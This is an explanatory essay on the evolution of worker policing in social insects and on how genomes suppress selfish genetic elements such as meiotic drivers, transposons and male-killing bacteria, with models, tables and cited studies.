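Honeybees fit the relatedness hypothesis, but they would also fit any other hypothesis in which workers' eggs are bad for the colony. A better test compares species whose queens mate once with species whose queens mate with several males. Early comparisons seemed to support the relatedness hypothesis. Workers policed each other in several honeybee species and in the common wasp, whose queens mate with several males, while workers' sons grew to adulthood in many species of bumblebees and stingless bees, whose queens usually mate once.

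Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller objected, in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, that such species are not independent evidence, since four kinds of honeybee may all police because a single ancestor did. They collected genetic data on 50 species (16 ants, 20 bees and 14 wasps) and compared branches of the family tree instead of counting species. The share of males that were workers' sons ranged from none to 85 per cent, but it was no higher, and if anything slightly lower, where workers were more closely related to nephews than to brothers.

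Their results were hardest to reconcile with the relatedness hypothesis in the 43 species where a worker is more closely related to her nephews than to the queen's sons. Workers in these species should have no genetic reason to prefer the queen's sons, yet in 30 of the 43 they produced less than a tenth of the males.

Comparisons between colonies of the same species pointed the same way. In four ant species, the parentage of males contradicted the relatedness prediction. Workers in three of these species adjust the ratio of females to males according to relatedness, so they can apparently detect it, but they do not use it to determine whose sons are reared. Only the wasp *Dolichovespula saxonica* behaved as predicted, as its workers policed only in colonies whose queen had mated more than once. Even this case is imperfect, because one male often fathers most of the brood, as Foster and Ratnieks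 (2001) pointed out in *The Effect of Sex-Allocation Biasing on the Evolution of Worker Policing*. The effective number of mates can then fall below two, which leaves the police slightly more closely related to the nephews they kill than to the queen's sons.

Two years later Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared 90 species and came to the opposite conclusion, writing, "It seems that the textbooks do not need rewriting." The news release *Why do some queen bees eat their worker bee's eggs?* (2006) reports that colonies reared workers' sons 100 times less often where queens mated with several males. Workers policed in every species with such queens, but in only 20 per cent of the species whose queens mated once.

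The larger comparison is better evidence on whether relatedness matters. Relatedness predicts policing in only seven of the 50 species in Hammond and Keller's earlier comparison, and their simplest test, which sorted species into two classes, had only three independent comparisons. They calculated that they would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a moderate one. Relatedness still doesn't explain why few males are workers' sons in 30 of their species, or why workers police in a fifth of once-mated species. Multiple mating seems to make policing very likely, but policing can evolve without it.

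Bumblebee species differ widely in how often workers' eggs survive. In *Bombus wilmattae*, where relatedness gives workers no reason to police, *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* estimated that about 85 per cent of males were workers' sons. In *Bombus terrestris*, fewer than 5 per cent of the eggs that workers lay in their own colony last more than two hours, because the queen and other workers eat them.

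One possible reason is that some eggs come from outsiders. Workers from other bumblebee colonies sometimes enter a nest and lay eggs there, which are unrelated to the residents. In *Policing is more effective against eggs of non-natal versus natal workers*, Holland, Zanette and colleagues put 744 worker-laid eggs into ten colonies of *B. terrestris*, some of them before the colony's own workers had started laying. Even at that early stage, the bees destroyed most of the eggs within 20 hours, leaving 24 per cent of those from the colony's own workers and 15 per cent of those from strangers. Defence against intruders, as well as the suppression of cheats within the colony, may therefore have helped egg-eating to evolve.

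### Are workers' eggs simply worse?

In 2004 Christian Pirk and colleagues proposed that workers remove each other's eggs because those eggs will probably die, an explanation that doesn't require conflict. They put combs of eggs inside wire-mesh pockets in the middle of strong colonies, where bees could not reach them. Of the queen's eggs, 81.0 per cent hatched, but only 22.8 per cent of the workers' eggs did. The bees would not have to know which eggs were dying, because replacing the workers' eggs as a group with better ones would improve the brood.

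If those hatching rates were typical, they would matter more than relatedness. If a failed egg leaves its cell empty and the queen has mated once, a worker's egg is worth 0.228 × 0.375 (hatching rate times relatedness), or about 0.09, to another worker, while a queen's egg is worth 0.81 × 0.25, or about 0.20. Eating workers' eggs would then benefit workers even in colonies where they are more closely related to nephews than to brothers.

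Other researchers did not find this difference. Ratnieks and Visscher had found in 1989 that workers' and queens' eggs hatched at similar rates, and in 2005 Beekman and Oldroyd found that queens' eggs hatched slightly less often. Since bees destroyed workers' eggs that were just as viable as the queen's, Beekman and Oldroyd concluded that the bees must be responding to something other than viability.

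Humidity may explain part of the disagreement. *Differences between queen- and worker-laid male eggs of the honey bee* (2009) describes an experiment on 1,080 eggs at three humidity levels. Among undisturbed eggs, those laid by queens hatched more often than those laid by workers at 30 per cent relative humidity, but there was no significant difference at 75 or 99 per cent. Ratnieks and Visscher had kept their eggs in nearly saturated air, which would have hidden any greater vulnerability of worker-laid eggs to drying out.

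The humidity around male eggs is still uncertain. The centre of the brood nest is often at about 40 per cent humidity, which is dry enough to harm workers' eggs. But drone cells are usually at the edge, where the air is slightly damper, and workers sometimes leave drops of water in cells that contain eggs. An experiment much like Pirk's found that 60 per cent of workers' eggs hatched. Low viability may therefore add to the benefit of policing, but the evidence doesn't support it as the whole explanation.

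### What the Cape honeybee shows

In most honeybees, relatedness and colony efficiency both favour policing, so their effects are hard to separate. They can be separated in the Cape honeybee, a subspecies from the far south of South Africa, because its workers lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females. Two of the nuclei produced by meiosis fuse, which restores the egg's second set of chromosomes. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that more than 99 per cent of the eggs laid by reproducing Cape workers develop into females this way, compared with less than 1 per cent in other honeybees.

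Each of these females is nearly a clone of her mother. If the queen has ten mates, a worker is related by 0.3 to her average sister, and therefore equally related to a new daughter of the queen and to a sister's clonal daughter. She gains nothing by replacing one with the other, so selection would not maintain policing if relatedness were the only reason for it.

In *Cape honeybees, Apis mellifera capensis, police worker-laid eggs*, Pirk, Neumann and Ratnieks compared how quickly colonies of Cape bees and of a neighbouring African subspecies removed queens' and workers' eggs. Workers of the neighbouring subspecies lay male eggs, as honeybee workers usually do. Both subspecies policed workers' eggs, including each other's. Pirk and colleagues inferred that worker reproduction must harm the colony and that policing persists because it makes the colony more efficient.

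The result shows that bees can keep policing without a benefit from relatedness. It is weaker evidence for the efficiency explanation, because the experiment did not measure efficiency. Cape bees may have inherited policing from ancestors whose workers laid male eggs. Each subspecies polices the other's eggs, which suggests a shared mechanism. In El Mouden and colleagues' model, too, policing can persist where it could not have begun. An earlier report, however, found no policing in Cape bees. Some Cape workers have become parasites of other honeybees' colonies, a failure of policing discussed in a later section.

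Laying workers may harm a colony by spending time fighting for dominance that they could have spent foraging or feeding larvae. They may also fill the nest with more male larvae than the colony can raise, or replace the queen's female eggs with male eggs of their own. The harm need not be large to favour policing. Suppose a colony whose queen has mated once raises 100 new queens, each related to a worker by 0.75, and 100 males. If the males are all the queen's sons, the brood is worth 75 + 25 = 100 to a worker that does not lay. If workers produce a fifth of the males, the brood is worth 102.5 to her, so policing benefits a non-laying worker if it raises the colony's output by more than 2.5 per cent. If unpoliced workers would produce all the males, the brood is worth 112.5 and the threshold is 12.5 per cent.

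A rise in output would also explain why policing can change with colony size. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that carpenter ant workers begin to police as their colony grows, although relatedness stays the same.

But biologists have rarely measured directly how much laying workers harm the colony. Visscher thought that laying might reduce a honeybee's other work very little. Normal colonies also have so few laying workers that their combined effect is probably small. The efficiency hypothesis depends on how much harm they would do if nobody policed them, which is harder to observe.

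### Killing males early

Foster and Ratnieks proposed another benefit, which comes from a different conflict, between the queen and workers over how much to invest in new queens and males. In a colony whose queen has mated once, a worker is related to her sisters by 0.75 and to her brothers by 0.25, so she does best if the colony invests three times as much in new queens as in males. The queen is equally related to her sons and daughters and does best with equal investment. In several ant species, workers shift the ratio toward new queens by killing male larvae.

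Workers kill surplus males as larvae because they apparently cannot tell the sex of the queen's eggs. By the time they can identify a male, the colony has already fed him, and the workers recover only part of that food. A worker's egg is always male, so workers that can tell it from a queen's egg can remove a male before he eats anything. Foster and Ratnieks's model therefore compares colonies that remove workers' eggs first with colonies that wait and kill all surplus males as larvae.

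If killing a larva wastes nothing, the model gives the familiar result that workers police only when the queen has more than two effective mates. If it wastes more than about 23 per cent of what the colony has spent on a male, selection favours policing however many mates the queen has. That figure assumes, among other things, that workers lay half of all the eggs. Foster and Ratnieks thought a loss above 20 per cent was realistic because carnivorous insects turn only about 45 per cent of their food into tissue.

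This could account for policing in the European hornet, whose queens have an effective mate number of only 1.11, but it explains much less about honeybees. When a queen has ten mates, a worker is related by 0.3 to her sisters and 0.25 to her brothers. She therefore prefers a ratio of only 1.2 sisters to 1 brother and has little reason to kill males to shift the sex ratio. Biologists have documented the killing of male larvae in ants but not in the hornets that inspired the model.

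### Whose interests do the police serve?

In all these explanations, selection favours egg-eating because it spreads the genes of the workers that do it, whether or not the colony raises more brood. Suppose a colony raises 100 males with or without policing, and workers would produce all of them without it. Policing then raises the males' value to a non-laying worker from 15 to 25 if the queen has ten mates, but lowers it from 37.5 to 25 if she has one.

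If the queen had mated only once, a worker would gain by destroying the queen's male eggs and sparing her sisters'. She would then use her ability to tell the eggs apart against the queen, and in some species this conflict leads workers to kill the queen. Honeybee workers protect the queen's reproduction because she mates with many males, which leaves most workers more closely related to her sons than, on average, to other workers' sons. Policing may also let the colony raise more brood, but that depends on how much harm unpoliced laying would do.

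Bees can police without calculating any of this, because they respond to chemical cues on eggs. A response that selection favoured in one situation can also persist in another. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* raises this possibility for a carpenter ant whose workers almost never lay while they have a queen. Even in groups without a queen, the first eggs took about 60 days to appear, and between 32 and 58 per cent of groups had laid none after 160 days. With so few worker-laid eggs to police, the ants may just destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain policing in honeybees, because Visscher's bees removed eggs that their own nestmates had laid in their own nest.

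In a honeybee colony that has lost its queen and failed to raise another, workers normally stop policing, and many begin to lay. The colony rears a last batch of males before it dies out, which is the workers' only remaining chance to pass on their genes. In *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, Châline, Martin and Ratnieks describe a colony in which policing continued. About one worker in eight had active ovaries, and these workers laid many eggs, but their nestmates kept destroying the eggs and the colony died without producing any males.

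## Does policing make others stop trying to cheat?

When a honeybee worker eats another worker's egg, she blocks only one attempt to reproduce, and the mother can lay again the next day. Yet while a colony has a queen, fewer than one worker in 1,000 has active ovaries, so most workers never try to cheat.

*When Resistance Is Useless* (Wenseleers, Hart and Ratnieks, 2004) proposed that policing explains this restraint too. If nestmates eat nearly every egg that workers lay, a laying worker loses time she could have spent raising relatives and gets almost nothing for it. Over many generations, selection then favours workers that leave their ovaries inactive, which the paper calls acquiescence. No bee has to learn that her eggs will be eaten, because the genes for laying stop spreading. Coercion can also act directly on an individual. In some ants, nestmates attack a worker with active ovaries,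 and her ovaries then regress (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*).

### How many workers should lay?

Biologists had made opposite predictions about how relatedness affects egg-laying by workers. In 1988 Andrew Bourke suggested that workers in less related colonies should be more selfish and lay more. In the same year Francis Ratnieks showed that low relatedness favours policing, which should lead to less laying. *Worker reproduction and policing in insect societies* (Wenseleers, Helanterä and colleagues, 2004) combines both effects in one model. The evolutionarily stable strategy in this model is the share of laying workers, *z*\*, at which no worker would gain by becoming slightly more or less likely to lay.

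The model assumes that laying workers do little else, so the colony raises less brood as their share grows. Some evidence from the prairie yellowjacket, a wasp, supports this. Observers never saw laying workers forage, and colonies without a queen produced about three quarters as much as equally large colonies with one.

In a colony without a queen, the stable share is

*z*\* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *r* + *kr*),

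where *r* is the average relatedness among workers and *k* sets how steeply output falls as more of them lay. If output falls in direct proportion, *k* is 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − *r*, the level of competition in Frank's model without policing. In a large colony that has a queen but no policing, it becomes

*z*\* = (1 − *r*)/(1 + (2*k* − 1)*r*).

This share is lower because a worker that stops working now deprives the colony of new queens as well as males. With *k* at 1, the two formulas give these values:

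| Queen's mates | Relatedness among workers | Stable share laying, no queen | Stable share laying, queen but no policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 70% | 54% |

So relatedness alone would leave more than half of honeybee workers laying eggs.

Policing changes the result because it lowers the benefit of laying without lowering the loss of work. Suppose that no workers lay and one begins to. Let *S* be the survival of workers' eggs relative to the queen's, *q* the number of laying workers it would take to match the queen's output of male eggs, and *n* the number of workers. The new layer replaces a fraction *S*/*q* of the queen's sons with her own, to which she is more closely related by 1/4. She also reduces the colony's output of brothers and sisters by a fraction 1/*n*. Laying therefore fails to spread if

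(*S*/*q*) × 1/4 < (1/*n*) × (1/4 + *r*).

Wenseleers and colleagues modelled a honeybee colony with 35,000 workers and a queen who lays as much as 25 egg-laying workers. Worker laying disappears only if policing destroys more than 99.8 per cent of workers' eggs. For a European hornet colony with 400 workers and a queen who lays as much as 2.5 egg-laying workers, the threshold is 97.7 per cent.

In a large colony, policing just below the threshold deters little laying. With the same honeybee values, the full equation gives a stable share of laying workers of about 49 per cent when policing is 98.4 per cent effective, 39 per cent at 99.5 and 14 per cent at 99.8. If half of 35,000 workers laid and only 1.6 per cent of their eggs survived, they would still produce over ten times as many surviving male eggs as the queen. Each worker would then compete mainly with other workers, whose eggs are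 just as likely to be eaten as hers.

Experiments on honeybees put egg policing at roughly 98.4 per cent, yet far fewer than 49 per cent of workers lay, which is a problem for the model. Relatedness alone cannot explain their restraint, and egg policing at the measured level does not fully explain it. Wenseleers and colleagues left out attacks on laying workers, which they acknowledged could push laying below their predictions.

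### A test in ten species

The model's qualitative prediction, that fewer workers should try to lay where policing is more effective, is easier to test. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) tested it in nine species of wasp and the honeybee. They measured the effectiveness of policing as one minus the survival of workers' eggs relative to queens' eggs. In one set of honeybee trials, for instance, 0.67 per cent of workers' eggs and 45.24 per cent of queens' eggs survived a day, so policing was 98.5 per cent effective. Where they had no such trials, they compared the share of workers' sons among eggs with the share among adults or pupae. Dissections showed how many workers had active ovaries.

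The correlation between policing and laying was −0.94, and it remained strong after a correction for shared ancestry. It doesn't rest on one odd species, either. In the four species where policing was at least 98 per cent effective, fewer than 3 per cent of workers had active ovaries. In the other six, between 6 and 32 per cent did. Six of the ten species illustrate the range:

| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
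|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| *Dolichovespula norwegica* | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Dolichovespula saxonica* | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

In colonies with a queen, more workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher (a correlation of 0.82), because less related workers police more effectively. Self-restraint among relatives would produce the opposite pattern, and that pattern appeared in colonies without a queen, where policing normally stops. In those colonies, fewer workers laid eggs where relatedness was higher (a correlation of −0.79). Kinship still restrains workers, but differences in policing hide its effect when a queen is present.

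Besides changing policing, losing the queen leaves the workers with only males to raise, which by itself increases the predicted share of layers in honeybees from 54 to 70 per cent. That change is far too small to account for the rise from 0.07 to 36 per cent, so the honeybee is good evidence for deterrence. The last three species in the table don't provide such evidence, because their workers laid no more, or hardly more, once the threat was gone. Something else must limit laying in those species. *Polistes chinensis* seemed to fit perfectly in 2004, when Wenseleers and colleagues cited 14 per cent with a queen and 25 per cent without, but the 2006 data put the share with a queen at 32 per cent.

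### Bees that develop as surplus queens

Female larvae face a similar choice before they can lay eggs, because each can become either a queen or a worker. A larva would usually gain by becoming a queen, since queens have far more offspring, but a colony needs very few queens. Honeybee workers keep most larvae from becoming queens by controlling their food. They raise queens in special large cells and give the other larvae too little food to develop as queens. Only about one female larva in 10,000 becomes a queen.

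Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* raise queens and workers in identical cells, which the workers stock with food and seal. Ferreira, Alves and colleagues (2024), in *Toward greater realism in inclusive fitness models*, compiled data on 21 of these species and found that on average 9.65 per cent of female larvae become queens. In honeybees and the stingless bees whose workers control caste through feeding, the figure is 0.07 per cent. *Melipona* workers kill or drive out most of the surplus queens soon after they emerge.

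This killing doesn't stop larvae from becoming queens, because all queens face the same risk. A larva that develops as a queen still has a small chance of heading a colony, while one that develops as a worker has none. In another stingless bee, *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, the killing is selective. Its workers raise normal queens in large cells, but some larvae in worker cells develop into dwarf queens. Dwarfs make up 86 per cent of the queens reared but head only 22 per cent of colonies. From these figures, Wenseleers and colleagues calculated that a dwarf's chance of success is 4.6 per cent of a normal queen's. Only about 0.6 per cent of larvae in worker cells develop into queens. Dwarfs also lay fewer eggs, which further reduces the benefit of becoming one.

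The damage that *Melipona* queens do to the colony limits their number. In early models, colony output fell in proportion to the share of larvae that became queens, which gave a predicted share of 14 to 20 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues modelled colony growth instead. Because workers die and need replacing, a colony in this model stops growing and can no longer divide once about 45 per cent of its female larvae become queens. This steeper loss lowered the predicted share to 9.97 per cent, close to the 8.39 per cent found in the eight species for which they had enough data.

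According to *Stingless bee classification and biology (Hymenoptera, Apidae)*, a *Melipona* female's caste still depends partly on what workers feed her, so it may be too simple to say that the larvae choose. Spare queens are also useful if the old queen dies, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that other stingless bees need replacements too and produce far fewer spare queens.

### When policing selects for stronger competitors

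Policing can also have the opposite effect. In Frank's model of competitiveness and policing, suppose that competing takes nothing from an individual's own vigour (*d* = 0). Policing at a fixed level *a* then leads competitiveness to settle at

*z*\* = (1 − *r*)/(1 − *a*(1 − *r*)),

which rises as policing gets stronger. Policing protects the group from most of the harm that competition would do, and that harm was what held relatives back. An individual can therefore compete harder for the part of the resources that the police don't protect.

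The outcome changes if competing uses up vigour whether or not it succeeds. The table gives the stable level of competitiveness for a relatedness of 0.25, calculated from Frank's fitness equation on the assumption that policing is fixed and free:

| Policing (*a*) | Competing is free (*d* = 0) | Small cost (*d* = 0.1) | Large cost (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.02 | 0.46 |
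| 0.9 | 2.31 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

In the first column, the group's output rises from 0.25 without policing to about 0.77 when *a* is 0.9. But its members also become three times as competitive, and if policing stopped, output would fall to zero, below the 0.25 of a group that had never had policing. Frank compares such a group to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but bursts the fish at the surface. In the last column, policing at 0.9 makes members so uncompetitive that output would initially be 0.87 even if policing stopped, although competition would then evolve back.

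Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much a cheat loses from a blocked attempt, compared with what it can still hope to gain. In the middle column, where the loss is small, moderate policing makes competition worse and only strong policing reduces it. Laying workers fit the large-loss case fairly well, because a worker that prepares to lay does less for her relatives even if nestmates eat all her eggs.

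All these calculations hold policing fixed while cheating evolves. In nature both can change, and *Arms race between selfishness and policing* (Dobata and Tsuji, 2012) argued that earlier theory had not fully captured how the two evolve together in conflicts over caste.

### Do punished animals behave better?

Outside the social insects, the evidence that enforcement deters would-be cheats is thinner. Christina Riehl and Megan Frederickson reviewed it in *Cheating and punishment in cooperative animal societies* (2016). Punishment can explain cooperation only if uncooperative animals would do better than cooperative ones when unpunished, but they found that such animals usually do worse. If cheating brings no advantage, its rarity isn't evidence that policing deters it. Riehl and Frederickson also found it unclear whether behaviour that looks like punishment evolved to limit cheating.

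Evidence of lasting effects is also scarce. An animal that gives way when attacked may later go back to its old behaviour, and *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* notes that many cases show no clear sign of long-term change. Some species don't seem to punish at all. In *No evidence for punishment in communally nursing female house mice*, females that shared a nest did not punish partners who had failed to nurse.

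Some fish do punish. *Commodity-specific punishment for experimentally induced defection in cooperatively breeding fish* (Naef and Taborsky, 2020) reports experiments on a cichlid whose subordinates help breeders raise young. The experiments separately manipulated the subordinates' ability to provide two kinds of help, and the group regulated the two kinds differently. Punishment may therefore support one form of cooperation and not another, even within one species.

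### What a quiet colony can hide

Enforcement can be present even when an observer sees neither cheating nor punishment, because a threat that works rarely has to be carried out. Cant (2010), in *The role of threats in animal cooperation*, describes experiments suggesting that hidden threats limit selfishness in some animal groups.

Members that don't cheat may still have the ability and the motive to cheat. In a honeybee colony with a queen, hardly any workers lay eggs, but they have kept their ovaries, and their restraint depends on signs that the queen is present. A month after she is removed, more than a third of the workers have active ovaries. By contrast, workers in several groups of ants, including fire ants, have no ovaries and can't lay eggs with or without a queen. Wenseleers and colleagues suggest that this could be the end point of acquiescence, but nobody knows whether the ancestors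 of these ants policed each other.

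## Why do most genes side against a selfish gene?

Different genes in a genome are not related to each other the way police and workers in an insect colony are, so kin selection does not restrain competition between them. They do share a body, and Ågren and colleagues compare them to passengers in the same boat. But in a sexual species, a gene moves into new family lines every generation, so it can spread even while it harms the bodies that carry it.

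### How a harmful gene can spread

Under fair meiosis, each of an individual's two copies of a gene ends up in half of its gametes (eggs or sperm). In meiotic drive, one copy ends up in more than half.

*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. In maize, an abnormal version of chromosome 10 moves unusually fast towards the end of the dividing cell that becomes the egg, and about 70 to 83 per cent of the offspring inherit it. In house mice, a block of genes called the *t*-haplotype produces proteins that impair swimming in all of a male's sperm. It also produces a protein that partly restores swimming, but only in the sperm that carry the block. Those sperm father 90 to 100 per cent of his offspring. Maize plants with two copies of the abnormal chromosome produce fewer seeds and poorer pollen, and mice with two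 copies of the *t*-haplotype die or are sterile.

A simple condition determines whether a new driver spreads. Suppose it enters a share *k* of a carrier's gametes and lowers the carrier's fitness by a proportion *s*. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has just one copy. A harmless variant in the same position would enter half of the gametes, which is enough to keep its frequency steady. The driver enters a share *k*, but its carriers leave only 1 − *s* times as many offspring. Its frequency is therefore multiplied each generation by *k*(1 − *s*) divided by ½, and it spreads when

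2*k*(1 − *s*) > 1.

In *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, Madgwick and Wolf (2021) credit this result to Egbert Leigh. If *k* is 0.9 and *s* is 0.3, the left side is 1.26, so the driver doubles in frequency about every three generations while rare, even though its carriers leave 30 per cent fewer offspring. Under fair meiosis, the same gene's frequency would fall by 30 per cent each generation.

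The condition assumes that drive happens in both sexes. If it happens only in males, the driver's average share is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, the left side of the condition falls to 0.98, and the driver dies out.

The fate of a successful driver depends on which individuals it harms. If one copy does as much damage as two, the driver spreads until every individual has two copies. The drive then stops because there is no alternative version left to displace, but everyone's fitness is still 30 per cent lower. If only individuals with two copies are harmed, the driver can stall at an intermediate frequency, because such individuals become more common as it spreads. The maize and mouse drivers have persisted in this way.

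### Which genes gain by stopping a driver?

Genes on different chromosomes are unlinked, which means inheriting one doesn't affect the chance of inheriting the other. Genes close together on one chromosome are linked and are usually inherited together.

An unlinked gene enters half of the gametes whether or not the driver distorts meiosis. Drive affects the gene only by changing how many of those gametes also carry the driver. When *k* is 0.9, nine tenths of them do, and offspring that inherit the driver have a fitness of 0.7. The offspring that inherit the unlinked gene therefore have an average fitness of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73. If the gene restores fair meiosis, only half of these offspring inherit the driver, and their average fitness rises to 0.85.

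But a gene right beside the driver enters nine tenths of the gametes, just as the driver does. For genes in three positions, the table compares how many copies a parent with one copy of the driver passes on, weighted by the fitness of the offspring that inherit them. Any gene would have a value of 1 in a parent without the driver. The calculation assumes that the driver harms its carriers even when something stops it from driving.

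| Position of the gene | Driver enters 90% of gametes | Drive stopped (50%) | Drive made complete (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On another chromosome | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Beside the driver | 1.26 | 0.70 | 1.40 |
| At the same place on the rival chromosome | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 |

Selection therefore favours unlinked genes that suppress the driver and closely linked genes that strengthen it. Hartl (1975), in *Modifier theory of meiotic drive*, found a similar result for drivers that kill individuals with two copies. Suppressors always spread, while genes that enhanced the drive spread only if they were linked tightly enough to the driver.

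Real drivers have gathered such helpers. In fruit flies, the driver *Segregation Distorter* has a tightly linked enhancer that strengthens its drive. Many long-lived drivers also lie in inversions, which are stretches of chromosome that have flipped round and no longer exchange genes with the rival chromosome. This keeps the driver and its helpers together. The mouse *t*-haplotype, for example, has five inversions.

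Leigh's comparison of the genome to a parliament rests on the fact that most genes are on different chromosomes from any one driver or far away on the same one. A mutation in any of these genes that restores fair meiosis can spread. Frank warns that talk of genes' "interests" can mislead here. A suppressor spreads because, from the first generation, it ends up in fewer offspring that carry the driver, not because it will eventually rid the species of a harmful gene.

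Veller (2022), in *Mendel's First Law*, asked whether the distant majority of genes does most of the suppressing. Genes on the rival chromosome lose far more from drive than unlinked genes do (last row of the table). In his model, where harm falls only on individuals with two copies, a new suppressor very close to the driver's position is more likely to become established than an unlinked one unless the driver enters more than 75 per cent of gametes. But unlinked suppressors have many more places to arise. In a species whose chromosomes never exchange genes, the first suppressor of a driver at 75 per cent would usually be unlinked if each gamete had more than two chromosomes of equal size. For a driver at 52.5 per cent, each gamete would need more than 11.

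If suppression lowers fitness, suppressors close to the driver gain a further edge over unlinked ones, because an unlinked suppressor's advantage is small and easily wiped out. Veller therefore concludes that, for weak drivers, a "party" of linked genes may keep meiosis fair more often than the parliament does.

Unlinked suppressors serve the organism because they share its losses and gain nothing from the drive. Sharing the losses is not enough, since genes close to the driver on its chromosome share them too and still gain by helping it. A suppressor's position is also simpler than that of a worker bee that eats eggs. Whether the bee's policing favours the queen depends on how many males the queen mated with, but a gene on another chromosome has no comparable way to profit from a driver.

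### When do suppressors spread?

Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, modelled what happens when suppressing a selfish gene lowers the organism's fitness. They studied "trait distorters", genes that increase their own transmission by shifting a trait away from what is best for the organism. One example is a gene on the X chromosome that causes males to have mostly daughters, who all inherit their father's X.

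They left out transposons (stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome) and drivers such as the *t*-haplotype, whose advantage does not come from changing a trait. They reasoned that the harm such a driver does is bad for every gene in the body, including the driver itself, so selection across the whole genome favours reducing that harm.

In their general model, a distorter first spreads through the population and lowers everyone's fitness to 1 − *c*(trait). An individual with a suppressor escapes that loss but pays for the suppression, which gives it a fitness of 1 − *c*(sup). The suppressor therefore spreads when

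*c*(sup) < *c*(trait).

The distorter then has no transmission advantage, but suppressing it still reduces its carriers' fitness, so the distorter disappears. This happens if the suppressor is active only when the distorter is present. If the suppressor is always active, the distorter becomes neutral and can remain in the genome without visible effect.

Weak distorters escape suppression because they do less harm than suppression would. In one of Scott and West's illustrations, suppression lowers fitness by 15 per cent. A distorter of strength 0.2 enters about 59 per cent of gametes and lowers fitness by 8 per cent, so no suppressor spreads. At a strength of 0.4, it enters 67 per cent of gametes and lowers fitness by 23 per cent, and suppression removes it. Real suppressors probably lower fitness by far less than 15 per cent, since many only silence a single gene, so the distorters that escape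 them should do very little harm.

They may not escape suppression for long, either. A mutation that makes a distorter stronger can spread as long as the extra transmission outweighs the extra harm. Selection therefore tends to strengthen distorters past the point at which suppressors can spread. Scott and West also found that stronger distorters usually disappeared faster once suppressors had arisen.

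A population still suffers until a suppressor appears. Scott and West divided the genome into a "cabal" of genes that would benefit from a given distortion and a "commonwealth" of all the rest. The cabal is usually small. They estimated that the cabal for a bias towards daughters in humans is about 4 per cent of a woman's genes, made up of the X chromosomes and the genes outside the nucleus. The cabal for a bias towards sons in fruit flies is the Y chromosome, which carries about 0.1 per cent of the genes.

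If the cabal is a fraction *θ* of the genome, and distorters and suppressors arise equally often per gene, the average distortion over long periods is about *θ*/(1 − *θ*) times the strength of a single distorter. If *θ* is 0.04, the average is about 4 per cent of that strength. A larger genome or a higher mutation rate does not change this average, because distorters and suppressors both arise more often.

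The result depends on how easily suppressors arise. If suppressor mutations were ten times rarer per gene than distorter mutations, the same formula would give an average of about 42 per cent. A large majority is therefore not enough unless some of its genes also produce a working suppressor mutation.

### How fast has suppression evolved?

The P element, a transposon, entered the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* from another species within the past century. Geneticists first noticed it in the 1970s, because crosses between males that had it and females that lacked it produced defective offspring. Ågren and colleagues report that American populations of the fly evolved a way to silence it in less than 40 years. The flies' cells make short RNA molecules that match the element's sequence and block its activity. The P element has since reached a related species, *Drosophila simulans*, where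 it causes deformities and sterility. Several strains of that species already seem able to silence it.

Similar RNA molecules silence some drivers. *Dox*, an X-linked driver in *D. simulans*, disrupts sperm carrying a Y chromosome, so that more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. Its suppressor, *Nmy*, is on another chromosome and began as a copy of *Dox*. Part of that copy is repeated in reverse, so its RNA folds back on itself. The cell cuts this RNA into short pieces that match *Dox* and silence it. Presgraves and colleagues note that suppressors often come from the drivers they silence, which may help to explain why some evolve so quickly, since the driver provides most of the sequence that the suppressor needs.

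*Wolbachia* bacteria live inside the cells of many insects and pass from mother to offspring in the egg. Sons cannot pass them on, and some strains kill male embryos. In the butterfly *Hypolimnas bolina*, this can reduce males to a few per cent of the population. Nuclear genes pass through sons as well as daughters, so a nuclear gene that keeps sons alive has a large advantage, especially when males are scarce. If there are 20 females for every male, the average male has 20 times as many offspring as the average female. In *H. bolina*, such a gene has suppressed the killing within a few generations. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina* (2019) traced the suppression to a single region of the genome, but noted that some male-killers stay unsuppressed for a long time. Surveys of another butterfly, *Acraea encedon*, found about 20 females per male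 in the 1920s and the same ratio later.

Selection for a suppressor must have been intense in both butterflies. The difference may be that a suitable mutation was available in only one of them, as the formula for average distortion would predict.

Plants have a similar conflict with their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. Mitochondria have their own genes, which usually pass only through the seed. A mitochondrial gene therefore loses nothing if the plant makes no pollen, and it gains if the plant makes more seeds instead. Several such genes cause male sterility. Nuclear genes also pass through pollen, and many plants have evolved nuclear "restorer" genes that bring back male fertility.

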